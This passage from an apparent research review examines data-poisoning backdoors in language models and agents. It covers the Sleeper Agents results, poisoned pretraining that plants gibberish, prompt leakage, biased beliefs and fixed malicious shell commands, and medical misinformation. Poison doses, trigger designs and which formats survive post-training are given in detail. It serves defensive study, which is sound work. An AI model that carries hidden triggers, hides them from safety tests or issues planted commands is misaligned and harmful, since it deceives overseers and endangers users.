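- If the rarity of the trigger is what matters, the passage after the trigger would survive as well, and only the passages without a trigger would fade.
- If the earlier contrast came from the choice of measure, the probability of gibberish would also fall as the corpus grew.
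- If spacing is responsible, packing the documents more closely would restore the lost memory. They would have to end at the same point in training as in the other runs, since later clean text would otherwise weaken them.

By the usual estimate, training at all three corpus sizes with three seeds each would take about 1.1 × 10²² operations, less than 5% of the computation in Souly and colleagues' suite. The repeated run with closer spacing would add about 3 × 10²¹ operations per seed. Several doses could share a run if each had its own trigger and the team checked that they did not interfere with one another.

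## Whether the effects survive training into a chat assistant

Most of the evidence on dilution comes from models that have only been pretrained, but the public uses assistants that have also been post-trained. A backdoor that post-training removed would not harm those users. In the published experiments, the gibberish backdoor clearly survives post-training at doses of a million poisoned tokens or more. Other backdoors have almost disappeared, usually when the clean data trained the model directly against the planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted with only 250 documents would survive post-training.

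### Sleeper Agents and the question it left open

In *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues reported that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor. They fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to write secure code when the prompt gave one year and exploitable code when it gave the following year. A second backdoor responded to a fixed string. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the trigger increased vulnerabilities as much as fivefold, while the models otherwise behaved much like clean ones.

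The team then tried three kinds of safety training:

- SFT
- reinforcement learning that rewards helpful and harmless answers
- adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them

None of the countermeasures reliably removed the backdoors. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. These models pass tests that use similar but wrong triggers, so they look safer than they are. The backdoors were most persistent in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective countermeasure, especially for smaller models.

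These experiments started from a working backdoor that the team had installed with a large amount of malicious fine-tuning data. Zhang and colleagues considered this a key limitation, because it is unclear whether a real attacker would have access to a model between pretraining and safety training. An attacker who plants text on the web can reach only the pretraining corpus. A backdoor learned during pretraining might be weaker because the poison is sparse, or harder to remove because the model learns it along with everything else.

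### Four attacks on models trained from scratch

Zhang's team was the first to test directly whether planted behaviours survive training into a chat assistant. They pretrained separate models for each of four behaviours at all five sizes in their suite. At the main poisoning rate of 0.1%, each model trained on about 100 million poisoned tokens.

The post-training data was clean. The team first used SFT on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations, to make the models helpful. For safety, they added the preferred answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people chose between pairs of answers. Some of those answers are harmful, so the team removed the ones a safety classifier flagged. They then applied DPO using the same two datasets, and put matched clean models through the same process.

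The team wrote the poison as conversations between a user and an assistant to make its effects more likely to survive. They used the chat formats of five existing assistants and avoided the format used in their own post-training, because an outside attacker would not know that format. Any effect in the finished assistant therefore had to carry over from the poison's formats to a different one.

| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Measure | Result after SFT and DPO |
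|---|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Share of responses with a perplexity above 100 | Up to 100% |
| Revealing the prompt | Yes | Share of the prompt recovered in up to ten attempts | More than a handwritten request gets from clean models, except at the smallest size |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | Share of responses that a safety classifier judges unsafe | No measurable difference from clean models |
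| Biased beliefs | No | Share of comparisons in which the model finds the planted answer more probable | At most 25 percentage points above clean models |

The team called an attack persistent if it had a measurable effect after SFT and DPO compared with the clean models. Three of the four attacks met this standard, which is modest because even a weak remnant of a strong effect would meet it. The team published only sample outputs from the models before post-training, so the experiment cannot show how much of each effect post-training removed.

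Chat training must have removed very little of the gibberish effect, since some of the finished assistants still wrote gibberish after every triggered prompt. Without the trigger, the perplexity of their responses was indistinguishable from that of the clean models, so a developer running ordinary tests would have no reason to suspect anything.

The prompt-revealing backdoor is harder to assess. The team scored each response by finding the longest series of tokens that appears in the same order in both the prompt and the response, then dividing its length by the prompt's. The tokens need not be adjacent, so a long response can score above zero just by sharing common words with the prompt. The comparison with a handwritten request is demanding, however, because the backdoor has to outperform a method that needs no poisoning. Over repeated attempts, the backdoor's success also rose faster than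 the handwritten request's.

### Biased beliefs without a trigger

The fourth attack affects every user who asks about a certain subject. The team chose 50 pairs of competing products and 50 pairs of things that can be compared factually, such as the heights of two mountains. For each pair, they wrote 50 questions with two possible answers, using 40 for the poison and keeping ten for testing. The planted answers for each pair always favoured the same side. The team chose that side at random for products and always chose the wrong answer for factual comparisons.

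The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the two prepared answers. After post-training, the poisoned models favoured the planted answer more often than the clean models did, for both products and facts. This is good evidence of a shift in the models' probabilities, but weaker evidence about what users would read, because a model can give the planted answer a higher probability than one alternative and still write something else.

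The dose was also large, at about a million tokens per belief (100 million tokens divided among 100 pairs). The team had written only 4,000 distinct questions for the poison, and the questions and answers were short, so reaching 100 million tokens would have required repeating each one hundreds of times. The result shows that a model can keep many planted preferences at once through SFT and DPO, but it is little evidence of how small a campaign for one product could be.

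### Why the compliance backdoor failed

To test the backdoor meant to make models comply with harmful requests, the team added the trigger to prompts from a public set of such requests. A safety classifier labeled about as many answers unsafe for the poisoned models as for the clean ones.

Zhang and colleagues first believed that safety training had overwritten this backdoor, a result that would have contradicted *Sleeper Agents*. Their revised explanation is that the models never reliably learned the behaviour. That would not conflict with *Sleeper Agents*, because Hubinger's team started from a working backdoor.

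The published samples from the 7-billion-parameter models fit the revised explanation. Before post-training, the model with the prompt-revealing backdoor copied a prompt of about 50 tokens, and the one with planted beliefs argued fluently for the favoured printer brand. The model with the compliance backdoor began an answer that became nonsense partway through. Copying text or stating a preference is simpler than answering an unfamiliar harmful request at length, and these models had trained on only about 5% of the data used for the original OLMo models. The team suspects that learning the compliance backdoor takes more poison or a more capable model. But they report no success rates from before post-training, so it is unclear how well the model had learned it.

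The attack failed at its purpose, but SFT and DPO did not restore the model's normal behaviour after the trigger. When the trigger followed a harmful request, the poisoned models often produced incoherent text with hints of unsafe content, while the clean model in the published comparison gave a safe answer. A classifier that looks for harmful content can miss this kind of failure. "Three out of four attacks persisted" is a fair summary of the attacker's success, but it understates how much of the poison's influence remained.

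### How small a dose persisted

The team tested smaller doses only for the gibberish backdoor, their strongest attack. They pretrained models of all five sizes at four poisoning rates, each a tenth of the one before, and put them through the same post-training. The paper does not give the average length of a poisoned document, so the third column of the table uses the length of Souly and colleagues' documents, 1,680 tokens, for comparison.

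| Poisoning rate | Poisoned tokens | Equivalent in documents of 1,680 tokens | Gibberish after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 million | about 60,000 | Up to 100% of responses |
| 0.01% | 10 million | about 6,000 | Similar to the 0.1% rate at every size |
| 0.001% | 1 million | about 600 | Clearly present |
| 0.0001% | 100,000 | about 60 | Not clearly present |

The actual documents were probably much shorter, at most a few hundred tokens each, because each contained a brief exchange in which the assistant replied with a short random string. At that length, a million tokens would be several thousand documents.

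The backdoor may have failed at the lowest poisoning rate because the models never learned it, rather than because post-training removed it. Souly's experiments make this the more likely explanation, since even 100 documents (168,000 tokens) were too few to create a backdoor in their raw models. If the two kinds of poison are about equally effective per token, none of the doses Zhang tested is a known case of SFT and DPO removing a gibberish backdoor that had formed.

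The sweep also did not test the most interesting dose, the 420,000 tokens in Souly's 250 documents. That amount falls between the dose that left no clear effect and the smallest dose that left one. A backdoor just strong enough to appear in a raw model might be easier to remove than one planted with a million tokens.

### What Souly and colleagues tested

Souly and colleagues make statements about persistence that are hard to reconcile. In an appendix on related work, they write that their pretraining attacks "do not persist through post-training". In the discussion, they write that they have not assessed how likely backdoors are to survive realistic post-training, and in the ethics statement they add that they demonstrate no attack that does. The latter two, more cautious statements describe their work more accurately.

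The experiment used Pythia models with the backdoor that makes them switch from English to German. Ordinary safety data trains a model to refuse harmful requests, so it would not be expected to discourage German. The team therefore built a substitute safety dataset from 2,000 German questions with English answers. German represents harmful behaviour, so answering a German question in English corresponds to giving a harmless answer to a harmful request.

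Because Pythia had not learned to follow instructions, the team first trained some of the models on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions and answers. They then trained the models on the 2,000 German questions, in 250 updates of eight examples each. The attack success rate fell to almost zero, with or without the instruction training.

A little training against the planted behaviour did more to remove the backdoor than a lot of unrelated text, since the same kind of backdoor had partly survived 995 steps (about 2 billion tokens) of further clean pretraining. The training methods also differed, so the content of the data may not be the only reason.

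Souly and colleagues ran a similar test on two GPT-3.5 Turbo models in which they had planted the backdoor by fine-tuning. One model had 90 poisoned examples out of 10,000, and the other had 180. Training on 100 German questions with English answers brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%, but not to zero. The team suspects that OpenAI's fine-tuning service changes only a small number of weights, which could make a backdoor planted that way easier to overwrite. The result is therefore weak evidence about poison from pretraining.

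Every example in the stand-in data opposed the planted behaviour, but a developer who does not know about a backdoor cannot prepare such data for it. The test therefore imitates safety training reasonably well when the backdoor causes the kind of harm that safety data already covers, but not when it causes gibberish or some other unexpected behaviour. The team also reports no post-training of any of the 72 models that it trained from scratch, so its finding about 250 documents comes only from raw models.

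Later papers cite Souly's study in opposite ways. Hu and colleagues cite it, along with Zhang's, as showing that pretraining poison causes behaviours that "survive SFT and DPO". That is wrong for Souly's study, where SFT nearly eliminated the backdoor planted in pretraining and DPO was not used. Hu's and Souly's papers share two authors, so this is more likely loose wording than a misunderstanding. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) cites Souly's study more accurately, as evidence that clean fine-tuning weakens backdoors.

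Later papers have also overstated Zhang's results. Tan and colleagues list compliance with harmful requests among the effects that can survive post-training, but it was the only one of Zhang's four attacks that did not measurably persist. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) describes Zhang's backdoors as persisting through "the full post-training pipeline", but Zhang's models were post-trained with only SFT and DPO, without reinforcement learning.

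### When clean preference training suppresses a backdoor

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) started from a compliance backdoor that did work. They planted it during SFT in Llama 3 8B and in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their SFT data consisted of 20,000 ordinary instructions and 4,500 harmful requests with refusals. Each poisoned example paired a request containing a trigger with a harmful answer. Poisoning 90 of the refusal examples (2%) was enough for a success rate above 90% straight after SFT. Without the trigger, the models almost never complied.

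Clean DPO and clean PPO each then reduced the success rate to nearly zero at every model size. PPO is a reinforcement learning method in which a separate reward model scores the answers. Both methods used the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, so they trained the model to avoid the behaviour that the backdoor produced.

Sanderson and colleagues argue that this training deactivates the backdoor without erasing it. Their evidence is that poison in a later stage works much better if the SFT data was also poisoned:

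- With DPO, poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs alone gave the 1.7-billion-parameter model a success rate of 92.8%. Poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples in SFT and 1% of the preference pairs gave 100%.
- With PPO, poisoning the preference data alone had almost no effect, even at 5%. Combined with poisoned SFT data, it produced a strong backdoor in the larger models.

The PPO result shows that the earlier poisoning mattered, but not that a dormant backdoor remains after clean training, because the model had no clean training between the two rounds of poisoning. The backdoor was still active when the poisoned PPO training began, so the second round may have maintained it rather than reactivated it.

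One experiment in the same paper tests this more directly. The team poisoned the SFT data for Llama, applied clean DPO, and then ran PPO with 5% of the preference data poisoned. This time the later poison did not restore the backdoor, apparently because clean DPO had weakened it too much, although a more effective attempt might have succeeded. A success rate near zero is therefore not enough to determine whether a backdoor is gone or only suppressed, but in this case the evidence somewhat favors lasting removal.

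### Why the results differ

The studies differ in so many ways that no single factor can explain their results with certainty.

| Study | Planted behaviour | Dose and form of the poison | Later clean training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues | Insecure code, among others | Large amount of fine-tuning data | SFT, reinforcement learning, adversarial training | Survived |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish | 1 to 100 million pretraining tokens, written as chats | SFT and DPO on general chat and safety data | Survived |
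| Zhang and colleagues | Compliance with harmful requests | 100 million pretraining tokens, written as chats | The same | Not reliably learned |
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | 250 pretraining documents (420,000 tokens), plain text | None | Unknown |
| Souly and colleagues | Switch to German | Thousands of sequences in resumed pretraining, plain text | SFT on 2,000 examples against the behaviour | Almost eliminated |
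| Sanderson and colleagues | Compliance with harmful requests | About 90 SFT examples | DPO or PPO on harmlessness data | Almost eliminated |

Whether the clean data opposes the planted behaviour best explains most of the results in the table. Zhang's and Sanderson's teams both used HH-RLHF for DPO. The gibberish backdoor survived this training, but the compliance backdoor did not. HH-RLHF contains many pairs in which a harmless answer beats a harmful one, which directly discourages compliance. Its pairs do not set normal prose against random characters, so DPO probably does little to change the model's response to a gibberish trigger. The comparison does not support a firm conclusion, because one team planted its backdoor in pretraining and the other in SFT.

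*Sleeper Agents* is the main counterexample, because adversarial training that targeted the unsafe behaviour failed to remove it. The models' size, their hidden reasoning and the large amount of malicious data may all have made those backdoors more durable. Opposing data probably weakens most backdoors, but a developer cannot rely on it to remove a firmly established one.

The dose could also explain part of the difference between Zhang's and Souly's results, but the two aren't closely comparable. The German-switching backdoor had a success rate near 100% in many of the Pythia models before the team trained against it, so it probably didn't disappear because it was weak to begin with. The dose may be decisive for the 250-document gibberish backdoor, but nobody has measured the dose's effect after post-training.

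Writing the poison as conversations may have helped Zhang's backdoors survive training into a chat assistant. The raw models could reproduce the five chat formats perfectly from memory, which suggests that they had linked the planted behaviour to conversation in general. But the team trained no models on plain-text poison for comparison. In Hu's experiments with agents, poison written as conversations was much less effective than poison written as ordinary prose, so backdoors do not always need the chat format to survive.

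Post-training in all these experiments was also lighter than what a commercial assistant goes through. Zhang's models went through two stages on public datasets, and Souly's Pythia models were post-trained on at most 54,000 examples. Longer post-training offers more chances to weaken a backdoor, but Lai and colleagues found that clean reinforcement learning can strengthen a dormant planted behaviour if that behaviour earns reward.

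Souly's team could run the missing test of the 250-document backdoor by putting its already pretrained models through clean SFT and DPO, at a small fraction of the cost of pretraining. Testing the models with 500 poisoned documents as well would show whether a somewhat stronger backdoor lasts longer. Other researchers could run a related test on the poisoned *Gaperon* models, which are public. Those backdoors switch the language of a text, so ordinary English post-training would partly counteract them, but the much larger amount of poisoned data would make survival easier. Only Souly's gibberish-backdoor models can settle whether 250 documents are enough to affect a finished assistant.

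## Whether a backdoor survives training into a tool-using agent

An agent with a backdoor can act on a computer, whereas a chat assistant with one can only write harmful text. Hu and colleagues tested whether poisoning only the pretraining corpus could plant an action that survives agent training. They trained models from scratch into command-line agents, which turn a request in ordinary language into a command for the computer to run. The planted action was a fixed, unwanted command. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the largest finished agents issued this command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts. That took about half a million short poisoned documents. With 2,500 or fewer, no finished agent reached 2%.

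### From raw model to agent

The main experiment used Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each pretrained on 100 billion tokens with a poisoning rate of 0.1%. Every model then went through three stages of clean post-training.

| Stage | Clean data | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Command-line and general examples in equal parts, plus safe answers from HH-RLHF | About 135,000 examples and 15,000 safe answers, five passes |
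| DPO | Safety preferences from HH-RLHF | About 9,400 pairs, three passes |
| RLVR | Command-line tasks with results that a program can check | 200 tasks, ten passes |

This is a harder test of persistence than Zhang and colleagues gave their chat assistants, because it adds reinforcement learning and trains the model directly on which command to give for a request.

The resulting agents had modest abilities. On 300 ordinary requests, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter agents began with the right word 67.2% of the time and gave the exact reference command 11.5% of the time. The matched clean model scored 64.6% and 11.9%, so a test of ability would not have exposed the backdoor. Each task also took a single step, so the experiment does not cover the long sessions in which commercial agents read files and run many commands.

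### Results for two kinds of trigger

The first kind of trigger was a string that does not occur in ordinary text. An attacker would have to put the string where the agent would read it, for example on a web page. To imitate this, the team added a short piece of context containing the string, such as a chat message or a log excerpt, to routine tasks.

The second kind of trigger was ordinary text, a family of file paths that would occur naturally on one organisation's computers. The victim's own request contains the trigger, so the attacker doesn't have to do anything after the model is released. None of the paths in the main test had appeared in the poisoned training data.

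The table shows results after all three stages for the more effective way of writing the poison, which was to state the planted rule in prose. Each figure is the average of three training runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| Trigger | Parameters | At least one success in 32 tries | Success in a single try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5 to 30.6) | 0.7% (0.0 to 1.7) |
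| Ordinary | 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4 to 83.5) | 10.9% (1.5 to 25.7) |
| Ordinary | 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9 to 96.7) | 50.9% (37.2 to 61.8) |
| Rare | 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0.0 to 3.6) | 0.1% (0.0 to 0.2) |
| Rare | 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3 to 9.4) | 0.4% (0.0 to 1.1) |
| Rare | 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8 to 20.0) | 1.8% (0.2 to 4.0) |

The averages rise with model size for both triggers, but results for neighbouring sizes often overlap. For the rare trigger, the worst run at 4 billion parameters barely beat the best run at 0.6 billion. If size made no difference, all three runs at one size would beat all three at another about one time in 20, so the rise for the rare trigger is likely but not certain. The evidence is stronger for the ordinary trigger, because all three runs at 4 billion parameters beat all six runs with smaller models.

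Success rates are lower when measured over single tries, especially for the rare trigger. Successes were also concentrated in a minority of prompts. The most successful 4-billion-parameter model with the rare trigger issued the command in 3.96% of single tries. If every prompt had been equally likely to trigger the command, about 73% of prompts would have produced it at least once in 32 tries, but only 20.0% did. Those prompts produced it in about six of the 32 tries on average. An attacker would therefore gain more from reaching many different requests than from having the same request repeated.

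The team counted a success when the agent's answer contained the command, but did not run the command. According to a language model used to judge a sample of these answers, 98.5% of the commands after the ordinary trigger and 93.7% after the rare one would have worked as written.

### How far the controls reach

The matched clean models never issued the planted command, and the poisoned agents did not issue it on the 300 ordinary requests. For the rare trigger, the team also ran the same tasks without the trigger or with a harmless identifier in its place. In these runs, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of responses after post-training. With 32 tries per prompt, it appeared at least once for up to 1.0% of prompts, not far below the smallest models' average of 2.1% with the trigger.

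Hu and colleagues report no equivalent control for the ordinary trigger. All the prompts in that test were requests to set something up, so the agents could have been responding partly to setup requests in general. A natural control would have been the same requests with unrelated file paths. Paths from the poison and new paths worked about equally well (92.2% and 92.0% after SFT at 4 billion parameters), which shows that the agents had not merely memorised certain paths. It does not rule out a partial response to setup requests in general, because both sets of prompts were setup requests.

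The difference in prompts also complicates the comparison between the two triggers. The team removed any task from the rare-trigger test that might elicit the planted command without the trigger. The remaining tasks had nothing to do with the command, so the agent could issue it only by abandoning the user's request. The command may fit more easily into a setup request. Some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% could therefore come from the prompts rather than the triggers.

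### Why the backdoor was hard to see before SFT

Right after pretraining, the backdoor was barely detectable in most models. The table shows, for each stage, the average share of prompts with at least one success in 32 tries.

| Trigger | Parameters | Pretraining | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Ordinary | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
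| Ordinary | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| Rare | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Rare | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

The 30.2% comes almost entirely from one model, which scored 85.0%. The other 17 models in the table all scored below 12%. Even the high-scoring model issued the command in only 11.2% of single tries.

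Raw models also score about zero on ordinary command-line requests, so a low backdoor success rate before SFT is little evidence that the model has not learned the planted rule. SFT on clean data taught the models to handle these requests, which made the backdoor visible, though not in every run. In at least one of the smallest models with the ordinary trigger, the success rate fell during SFT from 3.0% or more to 0.2%.

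DPO changed very little, probably because its data concerned harmful and harmless answers to chat requests. RLVR rewards commands that complete a task, but the planted command almost never appeared without a trigger, so the training rarely rewarded or punished it.

RLVR still reduced the rare trigger's average success rate at all three model sizes, by between a quarter and almost half of its previous value. The training used only 200 tasks, far fewer than a commercial developer would use. Longer training might reduce the weaker backdoor's success rate further, but there was no sign of this for the ordinary trigger at 4 billion parameters.

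### Stating the rule or showing the behaviour

The team wrote the poison in two forms. The first was sample conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the planted command, following the chat-style poison that Zhang's team used. These conversations came in 32 public chat formats, none of them the finished agent's own. The second was ordinary prose that stated the same behaviour as a fact, as if documenting how a system is supposed to work.

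The sample conversations hardly worked at all, even though they look more like what the agent will encounter in use. After RLVR, the largest models averaged 3.2% with the ordinary trigger, compared with 92.7% for prose. With the rare trigger, their average rounded to zero.

Hu and colleagues suggest that poisoned conversations teach a habit of response, which clean post-training conversations can easily overwrite, while poisoned prose teaches something closer to a piece of knowledge. SFT then teaches the agent to use commands but doesn't contradict that knowledge, so the agent can use it in a format that the poison never contained.

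Work on planting false facts in finished models lends this some support. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on 40,000 generated documents per fact, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. One false fact was that cakes usually bake at 450°F, 100 degrees too hot. The model then tended to use that temperature in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, although the documents looked nothing like those tasks. False facts carried over to such tasks better when the documents were varied than when they paraphrased a single text. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were less robust, but a rule about a trigger that appears nowhere else contradicts nothing in the clean corpus, so it should be among the easier claims to plant.

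Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trained some models on documents about the principles that Anthropic wants its model Claude to follow, and others on the same documents rewritten as questions and answers in a chat. The documents taught the content better, although the gap was smaller on a test of open-ended behaviour. The team's explanation is that a model acquires most of its knowledge from documents during pretraining and learns from chats mainly how to use it. A chat that contains a new claim might therefore teach the model that assistants make things up about that subject, instead of teaching it the claim.

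Stated facts have not always had such strong effects. In *Tell, don't show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) fine-tuned a chat model on examples in which it refused to give medical advice, together with statements that it should give advice about certain parts of the body. The statements raised the odds of giving advice, but only enough to turn a 1% chance into roughly 1.8%. In a second task, the effect grew surprisingly little between 330 million and 175 billion parameters. In this study, the training data also included examples of the opposite behaviour, whereas nothing in the agents' clean data addressed the trigger.

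A behaviour also seems less likely to last when clean training data discourages it. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, trained models on documents that described Claude as prone to exploiting flaws in how its work is graded, without showing any examples. In one model, the share of responses that did so rose from 4.1% to 7.2%. Post-training similar to a commercial developer's then removed nearly all of the increase in the worst behaviours, such as tampering with the tests for a piece of code, though some weaker effects remained. Describing a behaviour in prose therefore doesn't guarantee that it will last. Ordinary post-training discourages a general tendency to cheat, but not a fixed response to an unusual trigger.

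The comparison between Hu's two designs is also not perfectly controlled. The prose documents came in 50 styles and the conversations in 20, and variety was one of the things that helped in the experiments with false facts. It is unclear whether the models never learned the rule from the conversations or learned it and then lost it during SFT. The raw models almost never issued the command, but they were apparently tested only in the finished agent's format. Testing them in the formats that the poison used would show whether they had learned the rule.

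### What the small doses say about a constant count

Hu's team also lowered the dose for the rare trigger in 4-billion-parameter models, keeping the corpus at 100 billion tokens. Each row of the table comes from a single training run.

| Poisoned documents | Poisoning rate | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR | Single try after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 500,000 | 0.1% | 22.5% | 24.2% | 20.0% | 3.96% |
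| 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 2,500 | 0.0005% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The first row overstates the attack's success, since three runs at that dose averaged only 10.5%. In the last two rows, the smaller dose unexpectedly finished with the higher rate, 1.4% against 0.8%. On 1,000 prompts, that is 14 against eight, a difference that could easily arise by chance. But the smaller dose was also ahead, at 1.7% against 0.4%, when the team placed the trigger at a random point in the same tasks. The two models may really differ, probably because of chance variation between training runs, since the larger dose had been slightly ahead after SFT and DPO.

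The 1.4% seems to be a real trace of the poison, because the same model never issued the command on these tasks without the trigger. But the backdoor is very weak. The command appeared in roughly 22 of 32,000 single tries, so "persists at 2,500 documents" is a fair description only for an attacker who can tolerate more than a thousand failures for each success.

In another set of runs, the corpus grew with the model, from 15 billion tokens at the smallest size to 100 billion at the largest. With 250 poisoned documents, all five runs ended at 0%, including one with the ordinary trigger at 4 billion parameters. These results do not contradict the gibberish result, because 250 of these short documents contain only about an eighth as much text as 250 of Souly's. But they do show that the figure of 250 does not carry over from one behaviour and document type to another.

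The runs cannot show whether some larger number of poisoned documents would work at every corpus size. The clearest reason for doubt comes from the 1.7-billion-parameter models with the rare trigger. One run with 50,000 poisoned documents in 40 billion tokens reached 20.8%. Three runs with about ten times as many in 100 billion tokens averaged 4.0%, and the best reached 9.4%, so the backdoor was weaker even though the poisoning rate was higher. The extra clean text may have diluted the poison, or the 20.8% may have been a lucky result, and a single run at the smaller corpus size is not enough to tell which.

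The team also reports results for only two doses where the attack is strongest, with the ordinary trigger at 4 billion parameters. These are about 500,000 documents and 250, and the minimum for a reliable backdoor could lie almost anywhere between them.

A better test would use the ordinary trigger at 1.7 billion parameters, where the success rate has room to rise or fall. Researchers could keep the number of poisoned documents fixed and train on 20, 40 and 100 billion tokens, with three seeds each. By the usual estimate, the pretraining would take about 5 × 10²¹ operations, roughly as much as two of the team's runs at 4 billion parameters. Three seeds might still be too few, given how much results varied between seeds.

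### Whether larger agents are more vulnerable

Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable as their own, because attack success rose with model size and showed no sign of levelling off. In their main experiment, success did rise with size for the prose poison. But the experiment didn't test whether more clean text would dilute the poison, because models of all three sizes trained on the same amount of clean text.

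The team attributes the rise to larger models being better at retaining a rare association through post-training. The results by stage are compatible with this, since the steady increase with size appeared only after SFT. But the raw models could barely express the behaviour, so the larger ones may already have learned the association better before post-training. Or, as with Zhang's prompt-revealing backdoor, they may be better at carrying out the behaviour.

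Production training differs in other ways that could strengthen or weaken a backdoor. Many developers now add a phase between pretraining and post-training that focuses on high-quality data, and nobody knows how it affects poisoning. Clean data in this phase might weaken a backdoor, as later clean training did in the Pythia experiments, but poisoned data could produce a stronger effect than any Hu's team measured.

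The planted action was also about as simple as possible for an agent, because the model only had to reproduce one memorised command. A backdoor that adapts its command to the machine, or hides a different flaw in each program the agent writes, would require much more of the model. Hu and colleagues leave open whether poisoned pretraining data can plant such behaviours as durably as a single fixed command.

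## False beliefs and lower text quality from poison without a trigger

Poison without a trigger can affect every user, but clean documents on the same subject may contradict it. A developer can also find the planted behaviour by asking about that subject. The effect is harder to measure than that of a backdoor because clean models also make false statements, so researchers have to compare error rates between poisoned and matched clean models.

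Poison without a trigger may change a model's answers on one subject, as with the product preferences that Zhang's team planted, or make the model slightly worse at predicting all kinds of text.

### Medical misinformation in models trained from scratch

The main experiment on false beliefs comes from *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), by a team at the NYU Langone medical centre. The team had a commercial language model write 150,000 false medical articles, for less than $100 per 50,000. They mixed these into The Pile, a public training corpus that combines web text with collections such as PubMed, a database of biomedical research. They trained all the models from scratch, at two sizes.

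| | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.3 billion | 4 billion |
| Training tokens | 31.4 billion | 104.7 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 24 | 26 |
| Subject of the poison | General medicine, medications or neurosurgery | Vaccines |
| Poisoning rates | 0.5% and 1% | 0.1% down to 0.001% |
| Poisoned tokens | 157 and 314 million | About 105 million down to 1 million |
| Learning rate | Constant after a short warm-up | Falling |

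The doses for the smaller models were very large. The articles averaged 600 tokens, so 50,000 of them contain 30 million tokens. If each model's poison came from one field, every article appeared about five times at the lower dose and ten times at the higher one. The experiment also used different subjects, doses and learning rates for the two model sizes, so it cannot show whether larger models are easier to mislead.

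To measure harm, reviewers read hundreds of passages in which the models continued a short opening about a medical concept, such as its treatment or risks. The lowest poisoning rate that significantly raised the share of harmful passages was 0.001%, or about 2,000 articles in a corpus of 100 billion tokens. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the paper as reporting a 4.8% increase in harmful content at that rate. This almost certainly means 4.8 percentage points, or one extra harmful passage in about 21, because detecting a relative increase of 4.8%, say from 20% to 21%, would take thousands of graded passages per model.

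An increase of that size matters if many people ask a model for medical advice. But the models had not been trained as assistants, and several of the vaccine prompts mentioned dangers or side effects, which makes misinformation more likely even from an unpoisoned base model. The result is good evidence that a small dose of poison changes the text a base model writes, but weaker evidence about how a trained assistant would answer.

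The team tried three remedies on the larger models. At the 0.001% rate, they added an instruction to follow medical evidence, or gave the model a relevant PubMed abstract with each prompt. At the 0.1% rate, they fine-tuned the model for ten passes over about 16,000 medical questions and answers. None of these significantly reduced the harmful content. The result for the 0.001% model is not very informative, because poisoning had raised harmful content by only about five percentage points, and a remedy that removed the whole effect could still miss statistical significance in a small sample. The team also acknowledges that raw models are poor at following instructions or using supplied documents.

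### Why benchmarks missed the poison

According to NYU Langone, standard benchmarks did not reveal the poisoned models. These were two general tests of language and common sense and several sets of medical exam questions. This is not very surprising, because the poison concerned only about ten concepts in each field, while the exams cover thousands. A model could get every question about the poisoned concepts wrong and still have nearly the same average score. The main medical test has 1,273 questions, so chance alone could produce a difference of about three percentage points between two equally good models.

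As an alternative, the team built a program that checks a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of facts in the form of two concepts and a relation between them. It works in three steps:

1. GPT-4 extracts each medical statement from the answer as a triplet, such as a drug, "may treat" and a disease.
2. A second model matches the triplet to the closest concepts and relation in the graph, so that "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma".
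3. If the graph has no such triplet, the program flags the statement as potentially harmful. It reverses the verdict for negative statements, since "does not treat" is true when the graph lacks the treatment.

The graph had 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triplets. The program flagged 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful.

The program would perform worse in ordinary use than those figures suggest. Together with its overall accuracy of 78.1%, they imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the program flagged more than half of the harmless ones. If only 10% of a model's answers were harmful, roughly 15% of the answers it flagged would be harmful. The program made almost no mistakes on triplets taken directly from the graph or on scrambled versions of them. The matching therefore works, and most errors probably come from the extraction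 step or from true facts missing from the graph.

### The balance between true and false statements

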